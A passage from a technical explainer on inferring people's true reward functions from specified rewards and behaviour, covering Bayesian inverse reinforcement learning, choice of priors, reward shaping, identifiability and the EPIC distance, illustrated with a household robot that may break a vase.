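# Priors over reward functions: inferring what people want from the rewards they specify

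## Specified, true and inferred rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does and letting it search for the behaviour that scores highest. The scoring rule is the reward function, and a person has to write it down or find a way to teach it. This is harder than it sounds because people care about many things, most of which they don't think of while describing a task, and a machine that optimises the written rule gives no weight to whatever the rule leaves out.

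This section distinguishes three reward functions. The *specified reward* is the one a designer writes down, which many papers call the proxy reward. The *true reward* is the one that would express what the person wants. The machine cannot observe it, and the person may not be able to state it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) notes that users may be unable to find such a function by introspection. The *inferred reward* is the machine's estimate of the true reward, based on evidence such as how people act or which of two options they choose.

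In 1998, Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour and a model of its surroundings. Early algorithms returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem holds too little information to identify just one, so they computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead. The calculation starts from a *reward prior*, the machine's distribution before it sees any evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, its distribution afterwards.

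How closely the inferred reward has to match the true one depends on the use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that if a machine only has to imitate a demonstrator, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it produces good imitation. If the machine is supposed to serve somebody's wishes, the inferred reward itself has to be right.

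### A robot, a door and a vase

Most of this work describes the machine's world as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether a vase is still whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the *return* is the total reward along it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

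Many papers also assume that rewards are linear in *features*, which are measured properties of a state. The reward is then the sum of the features, each multiplied by its *feature weight*. The value of a policy therefore depends only on its *feature expectations*, the total of each feature that it collects on average.

The running example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019). Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. Suppose the reward features are reaching the door, taking a step and breaking a vase. Alice specifies the weights (10, −1, 0), but her true weights are (10, −1, −5). The route around the vase takes five steps and the route through it takes four. The discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

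| Route | Door reached | Steps | Vases broken | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the vase | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Through the vase | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

When the robot takes the shortcut, it gains 1 under the specified reward but loses 4 under the true reward, and this loss is its *regret*. The robot is working correctly, because it has found the optimal policy for the reward it was built to optimise. In the simulated room that Shah and colleagues built, the robot that planned with the specified reward did walk over the vase.

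Alice did not need to choose the vase's weight precisely. The shortcut saves one step, so any weight below −1 would have made the robot go around the vase, and −2 would have worked as well as −5. The problem was that her specified reward had a weight of zero for the vase. The same zero can mean that the designer does not care about a feature or that the designer never thought of it.

### From a choice to a belief

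Suppose the robot watches Alice cross the room herself. Bayes' rule turns what it sees into a belief about her reward function R:

P(R | choice) = P(choice | R) × P(R) / Z

P(R) is the reward prior, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. P(choice | R) is the *model of the person*, the assumed probability that someone with reward R would choose as Alice did. A machine needs such a model to learn anything about rewards from behaviour, because behaviour is evidence of what someone wants only if wants affect behaviour in a known way.

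The simplest model has people always choosing the best option, but people slip. The usual replacement is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better options are exponentially more likely but the best one is not certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in its simpler form, as

P(choice | R) = exp(β × return of the choice) / sum of exp(β × return) over all the options

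β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfection.

Alice walks round the vase. The door and step weights are fixed, β is 1, and the robot considers only two candidates for the vase weight, 0 and −5. It starts out fairly sure that vases do not matter, with a prior of 0.9 on 0 and 0.1 on −5. If the weight is 0, the way round returns 5 and the way through returns 6, so Alice walks round with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), about 0.27. If the weight is −5, the returns are 5 and 1, and the probability is about 0.98. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.242 and 0.098, and dividing by their sum gives a posterior of 0.71 on 0 and 0.29 on −5.

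Alice's one walk round the vase has nearly tripled the probability that vases matter, which is enough to change the robot's route. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over a distribution of rewards is the optimal policy for the mean reward. The mean vase weight under the prior was −0.5, so the shortcut was worth taking. Under the posterior it is about −1.4, and the shortcut stops being worth taking at −1. The robot therefore goes round the vase, even though it still assigns a probability of more than one half to nobody minding about vases. If Alice makes a second trip and walks round the vase again, the probability that the weight is −5 rises to about 0.60.

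The result depends heavily on β, which represents how careful the robot assumes Alice is. The same single walk raises the probability of −5 from 0.10 to only 0.12 when β is 0.1, but to 0.94 when β is 5.

Jeon and colleagues justify choosing this formula over other kinds of noise by deriving it from the fairly modest assumption that a person settles for good enough, making choices that on average fall short of the best by some amount ε. The Boltzmann-rational model is the distribution that fits this assumption and adds as little other structure as possible. A larger ε gives a smaller β. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's comparisons between answers, still typically relies on the formula's two-option version, usually with one fixed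 β for all annotators and comparisons.

It still has awkward features. The ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available, a property that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. If there is a second way around the vase, a mirror image of the first, the probability that a person with no feelings about vases goes through falls from 0.73 to 0.58, although nothing they care about has changed. The robot also has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, if a chair was blocking the direct path, Alice's walk is not evidence of how she feels about vases.

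A deeper worry is that β describes random errors, but people also make systematic ones. A doctor who has seen "asthma" on a chart may hold on to that diagnosis despite later signs of heart failure, and averaging over many such judgments does not remove the error. Horter and colleagues respond by lowering β for comparisons that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias. The models they trained this way preferred biased answers less often, even though the researchers had biased three quarters of the training labels. This is decent evidence that a better β helps. The method still relies on the premise that some stable true reward underlies people's choices, which Horter and colleagues adopt as at least a reasonable modelling assumption.

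### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Even a perfect model of the person and unlimited data would not determine the true reward. One reason appears in the calculation above, where both routes end at the door. The door's 10 therefore cancels, and the result would be the same if the door were worth 1,000. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a person compares two paths that both reach the goal. The person's answer can rule out rewards that favour walking on a rug, but it does not determine the goal's weight.

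Some changes to a reward function are invisible in a stronger sense, because they preserve the order of all policies in every environment. The obvious example is *positive scaling*. Doubling Alice's true weights to (20, −2, −10) raises the returns of the two routes from 5 and 1 to 10 and 2, which leaves their order unchanged.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were looking for safe ways to give a learning machine extra hints. Assign each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ the term

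γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The individual rewards can change beyond recognition while the optimal policies stay the same. To see why, give the robot's starting square a potential of 2, the three squares on the way through the vase 3, 7 and 4, and the door 0. With γ = 1 the four shaping terms are

(3 − 2) + (7 − 3) + (4 − 7) + (0 − 4) = 1 + 4 − 3 − 4 = −2

Each potential in the middle of the path is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is just the door's potential minus the start's, 0 − 2 = −2. The squares on the way round can have different potentials, say 6, 1, 3 and 5, but the five terms 4, −5, 2, 2 and −5 also sum to −2. The true returns therefore drop from 5 and 1 to 3 and −1, and the gap between them is still 4.

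With discounting, the shaping terms along a path of T steps sum to γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). On an endless path, the part with γᵀ goes to zero, and the rest depends only on where the robot starts. When an episode ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next move, and the final state has no next move. If the door has a potential of 20 and γ = 0.9, the four-step route collects 13.1 from it and the five-step route collects 11.8, so the robot gets a bonus of 1.3 for breaking the vase.

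Other kinds of hints can make the wrong behavior optimal. In Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at a goal. To help it, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Potentials prevent this because the rewards they add cancel out over any loop that returns to its starting state. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, for any other kind of added reward there is some environment and some original reward where the addition changes which policies are best.

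Two reward functions are *equivalent rewards* if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other, and any sensible distance between reward functions should treat them as the same. Sharing an optimal policy is a much weaker relation. The robot should go round the vase whether the vase weight is −5 or −50. But suppose someone blocks the way round, and staying put gives a reward of 0. The robot should then break the vase if the weight is −5, for a return of 1, but stay where it is if the weight is −50. A robot that has only seen Alice walk round the vase cannot be confident whether she would want it to break the vase or stay put.

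The noise in human choices helps a little in inferring the scale of a reward. If Alice always took the best route, the robot could learn nothing about the scale of her reward from her behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational Alice errs more often when less is at stake, so the robot can learn about the scale from how often she errs, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). But the robot has to know β already, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in reward. Doubling every reward and halving β therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) makes the same point about paid workers who compare items in pairs.

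Behaviour also can't show what people want in places they never go. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment and a person whose choices carry this sort of noise, the data cannot rule out potential shaping of the reward or any change to it on transitions that the person's policy never makes. Shah and colleagues met this problem in practice. In one of their rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so their algorithm inferred a vase weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to a different goal.

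So far the robot's evidence has been Alice's behaviour. She has also specified a reward, (10, −1, 0), and it is not obvious what the robot should then believe about her true reward. If it takes the numbers literally, it will break the vase, but if it ignores them, it loses its best evidence that she wants the robot at the door, which her walks round the vase could not provide. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a specified reward as an observation about what the designer wants, while other work builds it into the prior. In both approaches, the robot has to decide how much to infer from the zero.

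## What a prior decides when behaviour cannot

The vase example needed Bayes' rule for a single choice and two candidate weights. Realistic problems have long records of choices and, often, an unknown reward for every state. Ramachandran and Amir assume that, for a given reward function R, each choice is independent of the others, so the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices. They score an action by its *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the form that most later papers use, a person in state s takes action a with probability

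P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′

The 2007 paper treated the denominator as a constant, although it changes with R. As a result, adding 1 to every reward raises the score of any record of behaviour without changing anyone's preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the resulting formula ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their version keeps the denominator and treats β as unknown, with its own prior.

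The posterior over a thousand unknown rewards has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function, works out the best policy for it and compares the two posterior probabilities. The walk always moves to a more probable neighbour. It moves to a less probable one with probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors, so a neighbour a third as probable is accepted with probability one third. The normalising constant Z in Bayes' rule, which is hard to compute, cancels in this ratio. In the long run the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited functions approximates the posterior mean.

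They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and it recovered the true rewards much better than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but gave the method a uniform prior. It did well despite the wrong prior because the behaviour was informative. A wrong prior becomes a problem when the behaviour reveals little about the rewards.

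### Rooms without vases

Suppose the robot watches Alice for a year in rooms that contain no vases. It may learn very precisely how much she dislikes extra steps. But whatever she does, the probability of her doing it is the same number L whether the vase weight is 0 or −5. With the old prior of 0.9 and 0.1, the posterior probability of 0 is

L × 0.9 / (L × 0.9 + L × 0.1) = 0.9

The likelihood is the same for every vase weight, so even after a year the posterior equals the prior. When the robot enters a room with a vase, the prior alone determines its route. If the prior puts probability 0.1 on a weight of −5, the robot takes the shortcut, as before. If it puts 0.3 on that weight, the mean weight is −1.5, and the robot goes round.

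Gaps like this can also arise in the environment where the machine will act, if the person knows more than the machine does. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) use a puzzle with two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. The demonstrator knows which is which and goes straight to the gold. The machine doesn't know, but it can first listen at the doors, for a reward of −1. If it copies the demonstrations, it opens a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting. If it listens first, and its hearing is perfect, it gets 9. The demonstrator never listens, so the demonstrations give no information about the reward for listening. Vuorio and colleagues supply it through a separate prior over the rewards of states the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

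### What the common priors assume

The choice of prior can matter even when the behaviour carries some information. Suppose Alice never slips and the robot sees her walk round the vase once. The vase weight must then be −1 or lower, and every weight in that range explains the walk equally well. If someone then blocks the way round, breaking the vase returns 6 plus the vase weight and staying put returns 0, so the robot should break the vase if the mean weight is above −6.

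For a designer with no idea about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior, in which every value between −Rmax and Rmax is equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero. The Laplace has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the Gaussian. The table applies all three priors to the vase weight at two scales. The narrow versions have a standard deviation of about 5.8, so the uniform prior runs from −10 to 10. The wide versions are ten times as broad.

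| Prior on the vase weight | Mean after the walk, narrow | Mean after the walk, wide | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −5.5 | −50.5 | No single peak |
| Gaussian | −5.3 | −46.7 | −1 |
| Laplace | −5.1 | −41.8 | −1 |

The scale of the prior matters here, but its shape hardly does. The robot breaks the vase under all three narrow priors and stays put under all three wide ones, so Rmax, which looks like a technical setting, determines whether the vase survives in this room.

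The last column shows the *MAP estimate*, the single reward function with the highest posterior probability. For the Gaussian and Laplace priors it is the permitted value closest to zero, so a robot that relies on it treats a vase as worth exactly one step and will break it to save two. MAP estimates are popular because they take little compute. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, show that with a Gaussian prior and a faultless demonstrator, the estimate is the reward function nearest to the prior mean that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, one for each action the person could have taken instead. Computers solve such problems quickly. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of those inequalities, because if nothing matters, any behaviour is optimal. If the prior mean is also zero, the MAP estimate is that Alice doesn't care about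 anything. The posterior mean doesn't have this problem. A designer can also centre the Gaussian on a more sensible value than zero, such as the specified reward.

An algorithm can have a prior that nobody chose. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the earlier algorithm they compared theirs with returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator is optimal and the machine knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Its inventors had presented it as a way of choosing among rewards that fit the behaviour, without mentioning probabilities.

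All the priors in the table treat each reward as independent of the rest. A *Gaussian process* instead makes the rewards of two states more strongly correlated the more alike the states are, so evidence about one object can change the estimate for another. Suppose the robot's prior has mean zero and the same spread for bowls and vases, and it has learned in the vase-free rooms that Alice gives broken glass bowls a weight of −4. If the prior correlation between bowls and vases is 0.8, the expected vase weight becomes 0.8 × −4 = −3.2, and the robot goes round the first vase it meets. If the correlation is 0.2, the expected weight is −0.8, and the robot goes through it. The likelihood is as flat in the vase weight as before, so the whole inference from bowls to vases comes from the prior. This works if the designer's measure of similarity matches Alice's, but the robot can't check that from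 the bowls.

Other priors allow for more than one reward function. When demonstrations come from several people, a single reward fitted to all of them may describe none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which leaves the number of different reward functions open. The sampler repeatedly reassigns each demonstration to a group, with probability proportional to the group's size and to how well its reward explains the behaviour. A parameter, α, controls how likely the sampler is to start a new group. With α set to 5 and 20 demonstrations to sort, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is about 8.5. The demonstrations came from two types of expert, and the sampler found two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly.

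The sorting did much worse with three types of expert, because their routes overlapped too much. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.58 in one grid and 0.48 in another, and no tested value of α improved on the 0.58. The first grid happened to have no blue objects, so an expert who liked blue and disliked red wandered around avoiding red. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How apply the same kind of prior to a single record of behaviour, dividing it into pieces that much simpler reward functions can explain.

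A prior can also come from experience with other people or tasks. If the robot has worked in ten households and vases mattered in seven of them, a standard estimate of the probability that they matter to Alice is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. With a weight of −5 in those households, the mean is −3.3, and the robot goes round the vases from the first day. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu et al., 2019) similarly used demonstrations of other tasks to learn more from a few demonstrations of a new one. I think this is the most defensible kind of guess, because it is based on some data, but it still assumes that the new person resembles the old ones.

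### Why no prior is neutral

A designer who picks a uniform prior to reflect ignorance still has to choose what it is uniform over, and that choice can favour one behaviour over another. If the vase weight is uniform between −10 and 0, the chance that it lies below −1 is 0.9, so before seeing any evidence the robot is 90% sure that Alice would want it to go round. If the detour takes five extra steps instead of one, the threshold moves to −5 and the chance drops to 0.5. A prior that was evenly balanced between the two routes whether the detour took one extra step or five would need half its probability below −5, half above −1 and none in between, which is an implausible belief about vases.

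Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use a two-state example to prove that the uniform box prior can favour some policies over others. To make the example concrete, suppose a person stands in a hall and can either stay there or walk into a study, which has no way out. In the study they can read or sleep. The rewards for staying, walking, reading and sleeping are drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. The discount factor is close to 1, so the one-time reward for walking hardly matters compared with the rewards for staying, reading and sleeping, which can be repeated forever.

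There are four deterministic policies, because a policy must also specify what the person would do if they were in the study. "Stay in the hall, but read if in the study" is optimal when staying beats reading and reading beats sleeping. The three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, so their six possible orders are equally likely and this policy has probability 1/6. Lazzati and Metelli get the same answer by integration, as a volume of 8/3 in a box of volume 16. "Stay, but sleep if in the study" also has probability 1/6. "Go and read" is optimal whenever reading is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3, and "go and sleep" has the same probability.

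A prior that treats all rewards alike gives a probability of 2/3 to the person leaving the hall, because the study has two chances to contain something good and the hall has only one. Even before observing anyone, a machine with this prior predicts that people will head for places with more options.

If rewards depend only on the state, the effect can be more extreme. A person who paces between two rooms forever is acting optimally only if both rooms have exactly the same reward, and a uniform prior gives that a probability of zero.

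The box prior's bias comes from the layout. Lazzati and Metelli also show that if the transition probabilities are random and uniform, the box prior treats all deterministic policies equally on average, at least for faultless experts. But a robot works in one particular house, where the prior can still be biased.

Lazzati and Metelli remedy this by making the prior uniform over different quantities. Any reward function that makes a given policy optimal can be reconstructed from the value of each state under that policy and how far each alternative action falls short. They put limits on these quantities instead of on the rewards. The same limits cover more of the space of rewards for some policies than for others, so they also correct for that difference. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability, which is 1/4 in the example. They construct similar priors for two models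 of noisy experts.

These priors are practical because the mean reward after seeing the expert's policy, called the *reward centroid*, has a simple formula and can be computed without a random walk over reward functions. For a faultless expert, up to scaling, the centroid gives 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to the alternatives. For a Boltzmann-rational expert who visits every state, an action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the expert's most likely action in that state. If Alice turns towards the way round 80% of the time and towards the vase 20%, the rewards are log(0.8/0.8) = 0 and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

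The centroids reward something close to copying, though. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that the action "left" moved the machine right. When the machine planned with the centroid, it mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the places the expert had visited, much as a policy built only to mimic would. A reward of 1 for each of Alice's steps has no term for broken glass, so it is little help in a new room. Lazzati and Metelli also acknowledge that the prior may be lopsided again outside the environment where the expert acted, and they treat it as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the expert. The two rooms with different detours suggest that this limit is hard to avoid.

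### Simplicity and irrationality

Favouring simple explanations, instead of spreading probability evenly, fails when the machine has to learn how a person errs as well as what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A person can be modelled as a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and slips. Suppose a machine knows the person's complete policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. This is far more than any robot will know. If the planner is unrestricted, the person's behaviour still rules out no reward function, because for any reward there is some planner, however odd, that turns it into the observed policy.

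Simplicity is supposed to rule out the odd pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. If a pair fits the person's behaviour, a program that contains the pair needs only a few extra lines to run the planner on the reward and print the policy. So the shortest description of a fitting pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.

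The policy, in turn, can be made into several absurd pairs with a few extra lines:

- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does;
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy does;
- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything.

Each of these pairs is therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, so a simplicity prior cannot make them much less probable than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann add, less formally, that the true pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information.

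The reversed pair is the most worrying. Alice may walk round the vase because she dislikes broken vases and plans well, or because she loves broken vases and reliably gets the opposite of what she wants. A robot that accepted the second explanation would break vases to please her. The simpler Boltzmann formula, which compares the returns of whole routes, has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves the predicted choice of route unchanged.

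One reply is that "a fixed number of bits" might be a lot. A simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits changes the probability by a factor of 1,024. The theorem shows that the gap doesn't grow with the complexity of the person, but it doesn't show that the gap is small. This gives some reason to discount the absurd pairs in general, but not much reason to discount the reversed one, which adds about two minus signs.

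A better reply is to restrict the planner. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give β a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, so their method excludes a perverse Alice from the start. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that reward learning needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply. The assumption here is very mild, namely that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

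*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) replaces the Boltzmann formula with a milder assumption. Its method first infers a distribution over people's policies from their behaviour, then infers the rewards using only a prior on how close to optimal those policies are. The paper applies this method to groups, where the same act can come from a wish to help or a wish to harm. Watching the same people in different groups can separate what they want for themselves from how much they care about others, although the proof assumes that everyone plays a noisy kind of equilibrium. More varied evidence like this reduces the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, but it doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes the machine already knows the entire policy.

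Asking Alice directly does not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she means what she says. People routinely make this assumption about each other, though. The theorem rules out learning wishes and biases together from only behaviour and a prior that favours short programs. It is much less of a problem for methods that explicitly start from a weak assumption about human competence.

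### Keeping every reward that fits

A machine could also keep every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which later papers call the *feasible reward set*. After Alice's faultless walk round the vase, the feasible set for the vase weight is every value of −1 or below, and working this out requires neither Rmax nor a prior.

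The classic version does need a perfect demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with a declared bound for each demonstrator, for example that their behaviour falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible. Each demonstrator then rules out the rewards under which they would be doing worse than declared, and the feasible set consists of the rewards that survive every demonstrator. Adding people can only shrink it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set certainly shrinks if the newcomer spends enough time on actions nobody has shown before and has a tight enough bound. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends 20% of their time outside these, a bound below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is enough. (The bound is so small because they scale all the rewards to sum to 1.)

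This can work even when every demonstrator is bad. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the reward they recovered. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and here they often did the wrong thing.

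The set of rewards that fit the behaviour does not rank its members. When someone blocks the way round the vase, weights between −6 and −1 favour breaking it and weights below −6 favour staying put, but the robot still has to do something. Lazzati and Metelli sort the methods for choosing into best-case, worst-case and average-case. A best-case method picks any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. An average-case method needs weights on the rewards, and those weights are themselves a prior.

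A worst-case method picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. It has no explicit prior, but its choice depends on the size of the box of allowed weights, as it did with the uniform prior. The method needs a box because, with no lower limit on the vase weight, the regret from breaking the vase has no limit either. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where the worst-case regret of every policy is infinite. If the weight can go down to −10, breaking the vase risks a regret of 4 and staying put risks 5, so the robot breaks it. If the weight can go down to −100, breaking the vase risks a regret of 94, so the robot stays put.

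Kim and colleagues run into the same difficulty. Their set always contains a reward that is equal everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. To get a more useful one, they choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known to be poor. This is sensible, and it did well when they trained a small language model to call arithmetic tools, but the demonstrations don't supply this preference among rewards. The declared bounds are also a risk, because if a demonstrator is worse than declared, the set may exclude the true reward, and more data won't bring it back. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting loose and tightening them while checking performance.

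The feasible set therefore best describes what Alice's behaviour has established about what she wants, but it isn't enough to act on.

### What machines can now compute

For a long time the choice of prior was partly academic, because Bayesian methods only worked on small problems. A sampler like PolicyWalk has to find the best policy for each reward function it considers. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes a subtraction:

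R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected best Q-value in the next state)

Before Alice's first step on the way round, the Q-value is 5. After it, the best Q-value is 6, because one fewer step remains. The reward for the step is therefore 5 − 6 = −1, as it should be.

The method trains a neural network to predict the mean, spread and correlations of the Q-values, then derives a distribution over rewards from these. It approximates the posterior using Gaussians rather than computing it exactly, which lets it handle Lunar Lander, a motorway driving simulator and two Atari games. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels.

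In exact Bayesian inference, the reward at a state with no evidence keeps its prior. The approximation instead applies the prior as a penalty during training, and only at the states included in training. In a large environment, the reward estimate at a state far from all of these may depend on neither evidence nor the prior, only on the network's extrapolation. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert never visited, for instance from the machine's own attempts at the task.

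A machine can also seek the evidence it lacks. The robot that spent a year in rooms without vases would learn more from one walk past a vase, if it knew to ask for one. Choosing what to ask for is tricky. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One grid has a jail that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them at random. The expert never becomes more predictable there, so the method can keep asking about the jail forever. The paper's alternative asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about where the machine's current policy loses value.

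The method guarantees that, after enough demonstrations, the policy's regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It calculates that probability from the machine's own posterior and takes β as known. If the prior gives no weight to the possibility that vases matter, the robot can meet the 95% standard and still break the vase.

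## What it means for two reward functions to be close

No method recovers Alice's true reward function exactly, so we need a distance between reward functions to measure how wrong the inferred one is. The obvious candidate is the straight-line distance between their feature weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight.

This distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Alice's specified weights are (10, −1, 0). Doubling them to (20, −2, 0) moves them about 10 units and changes nothing the robot does. Setting the vase weight to −1.5 moves them only 1.5 units but makes the robot go round the vase. The true weights, (10, −1, −5), are 5 units from the specified ones, so the harmless doubling is about twice as large as the error that makes the robot break Alice's vase.

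The distance can also be tiny between two opposite reward functions. Dividing the true weights by 1,000 gives (0.01, −0.001, −0.005). Flipping all the signs then gives weights that are only 0.02 away from these but rank routes in the opposite order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the same can be done with any reward function that isn't constant.

Another approach is to compare behaviour rather than reward values, by training a policy on the inferred reward and scoring it with the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and when the policy does badly, the cause may be the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead, because rewards with the same best route, like those with vase weights of −5 and −50, can have different best routes once someone blocks that one.

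*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) arranges measures of reward error from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the best action matches, and the strongest require the whole reward function to match. A useful distance has to fall between these. It should ignore differences that can never affect behaviour, such as scaling and potential shaping, and count the rest. That makes it a *pseudometric*, a distance that may be zero between two different objects. Like an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third object is never shorter than going directly.

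### Building EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance for reward functions, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It takes three steps.

The first step removes shaping by putting each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, and M is the average reward over all moves. The researcher picks the distributions of actions and destinations used in these averages, which can include moves the robot couldn't make.

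Suppose γ is 1, the vase's square has a potential of 3, and every other square has a potential of 0. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for every move into the vase's square and subtracts 3 from the reward for every move out of it. In the standard form of a move into the square, these changes cancel, because the reward rises by 3 and m(s′), the average reward for leaving the square, falls by 3. (Both m(s′) and m(s) also rise slightly because some of the moves they average over end at the vase, but these rises cancel because the standard form adds m(s′) and subtracts m(s).) The last term, which contains M, cancels any constant added to all the rewards.

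The second step removes scale. It takes the Pearson correlation between the two standardised rewards over a *coverage distribution*, which is a chosen distribution over transitions. Doubling one reward function leaves the correlation unchanged. The third step turns the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum of 1. Two unrelated rewards, with a correlation of 0, are about 0.71 apart.

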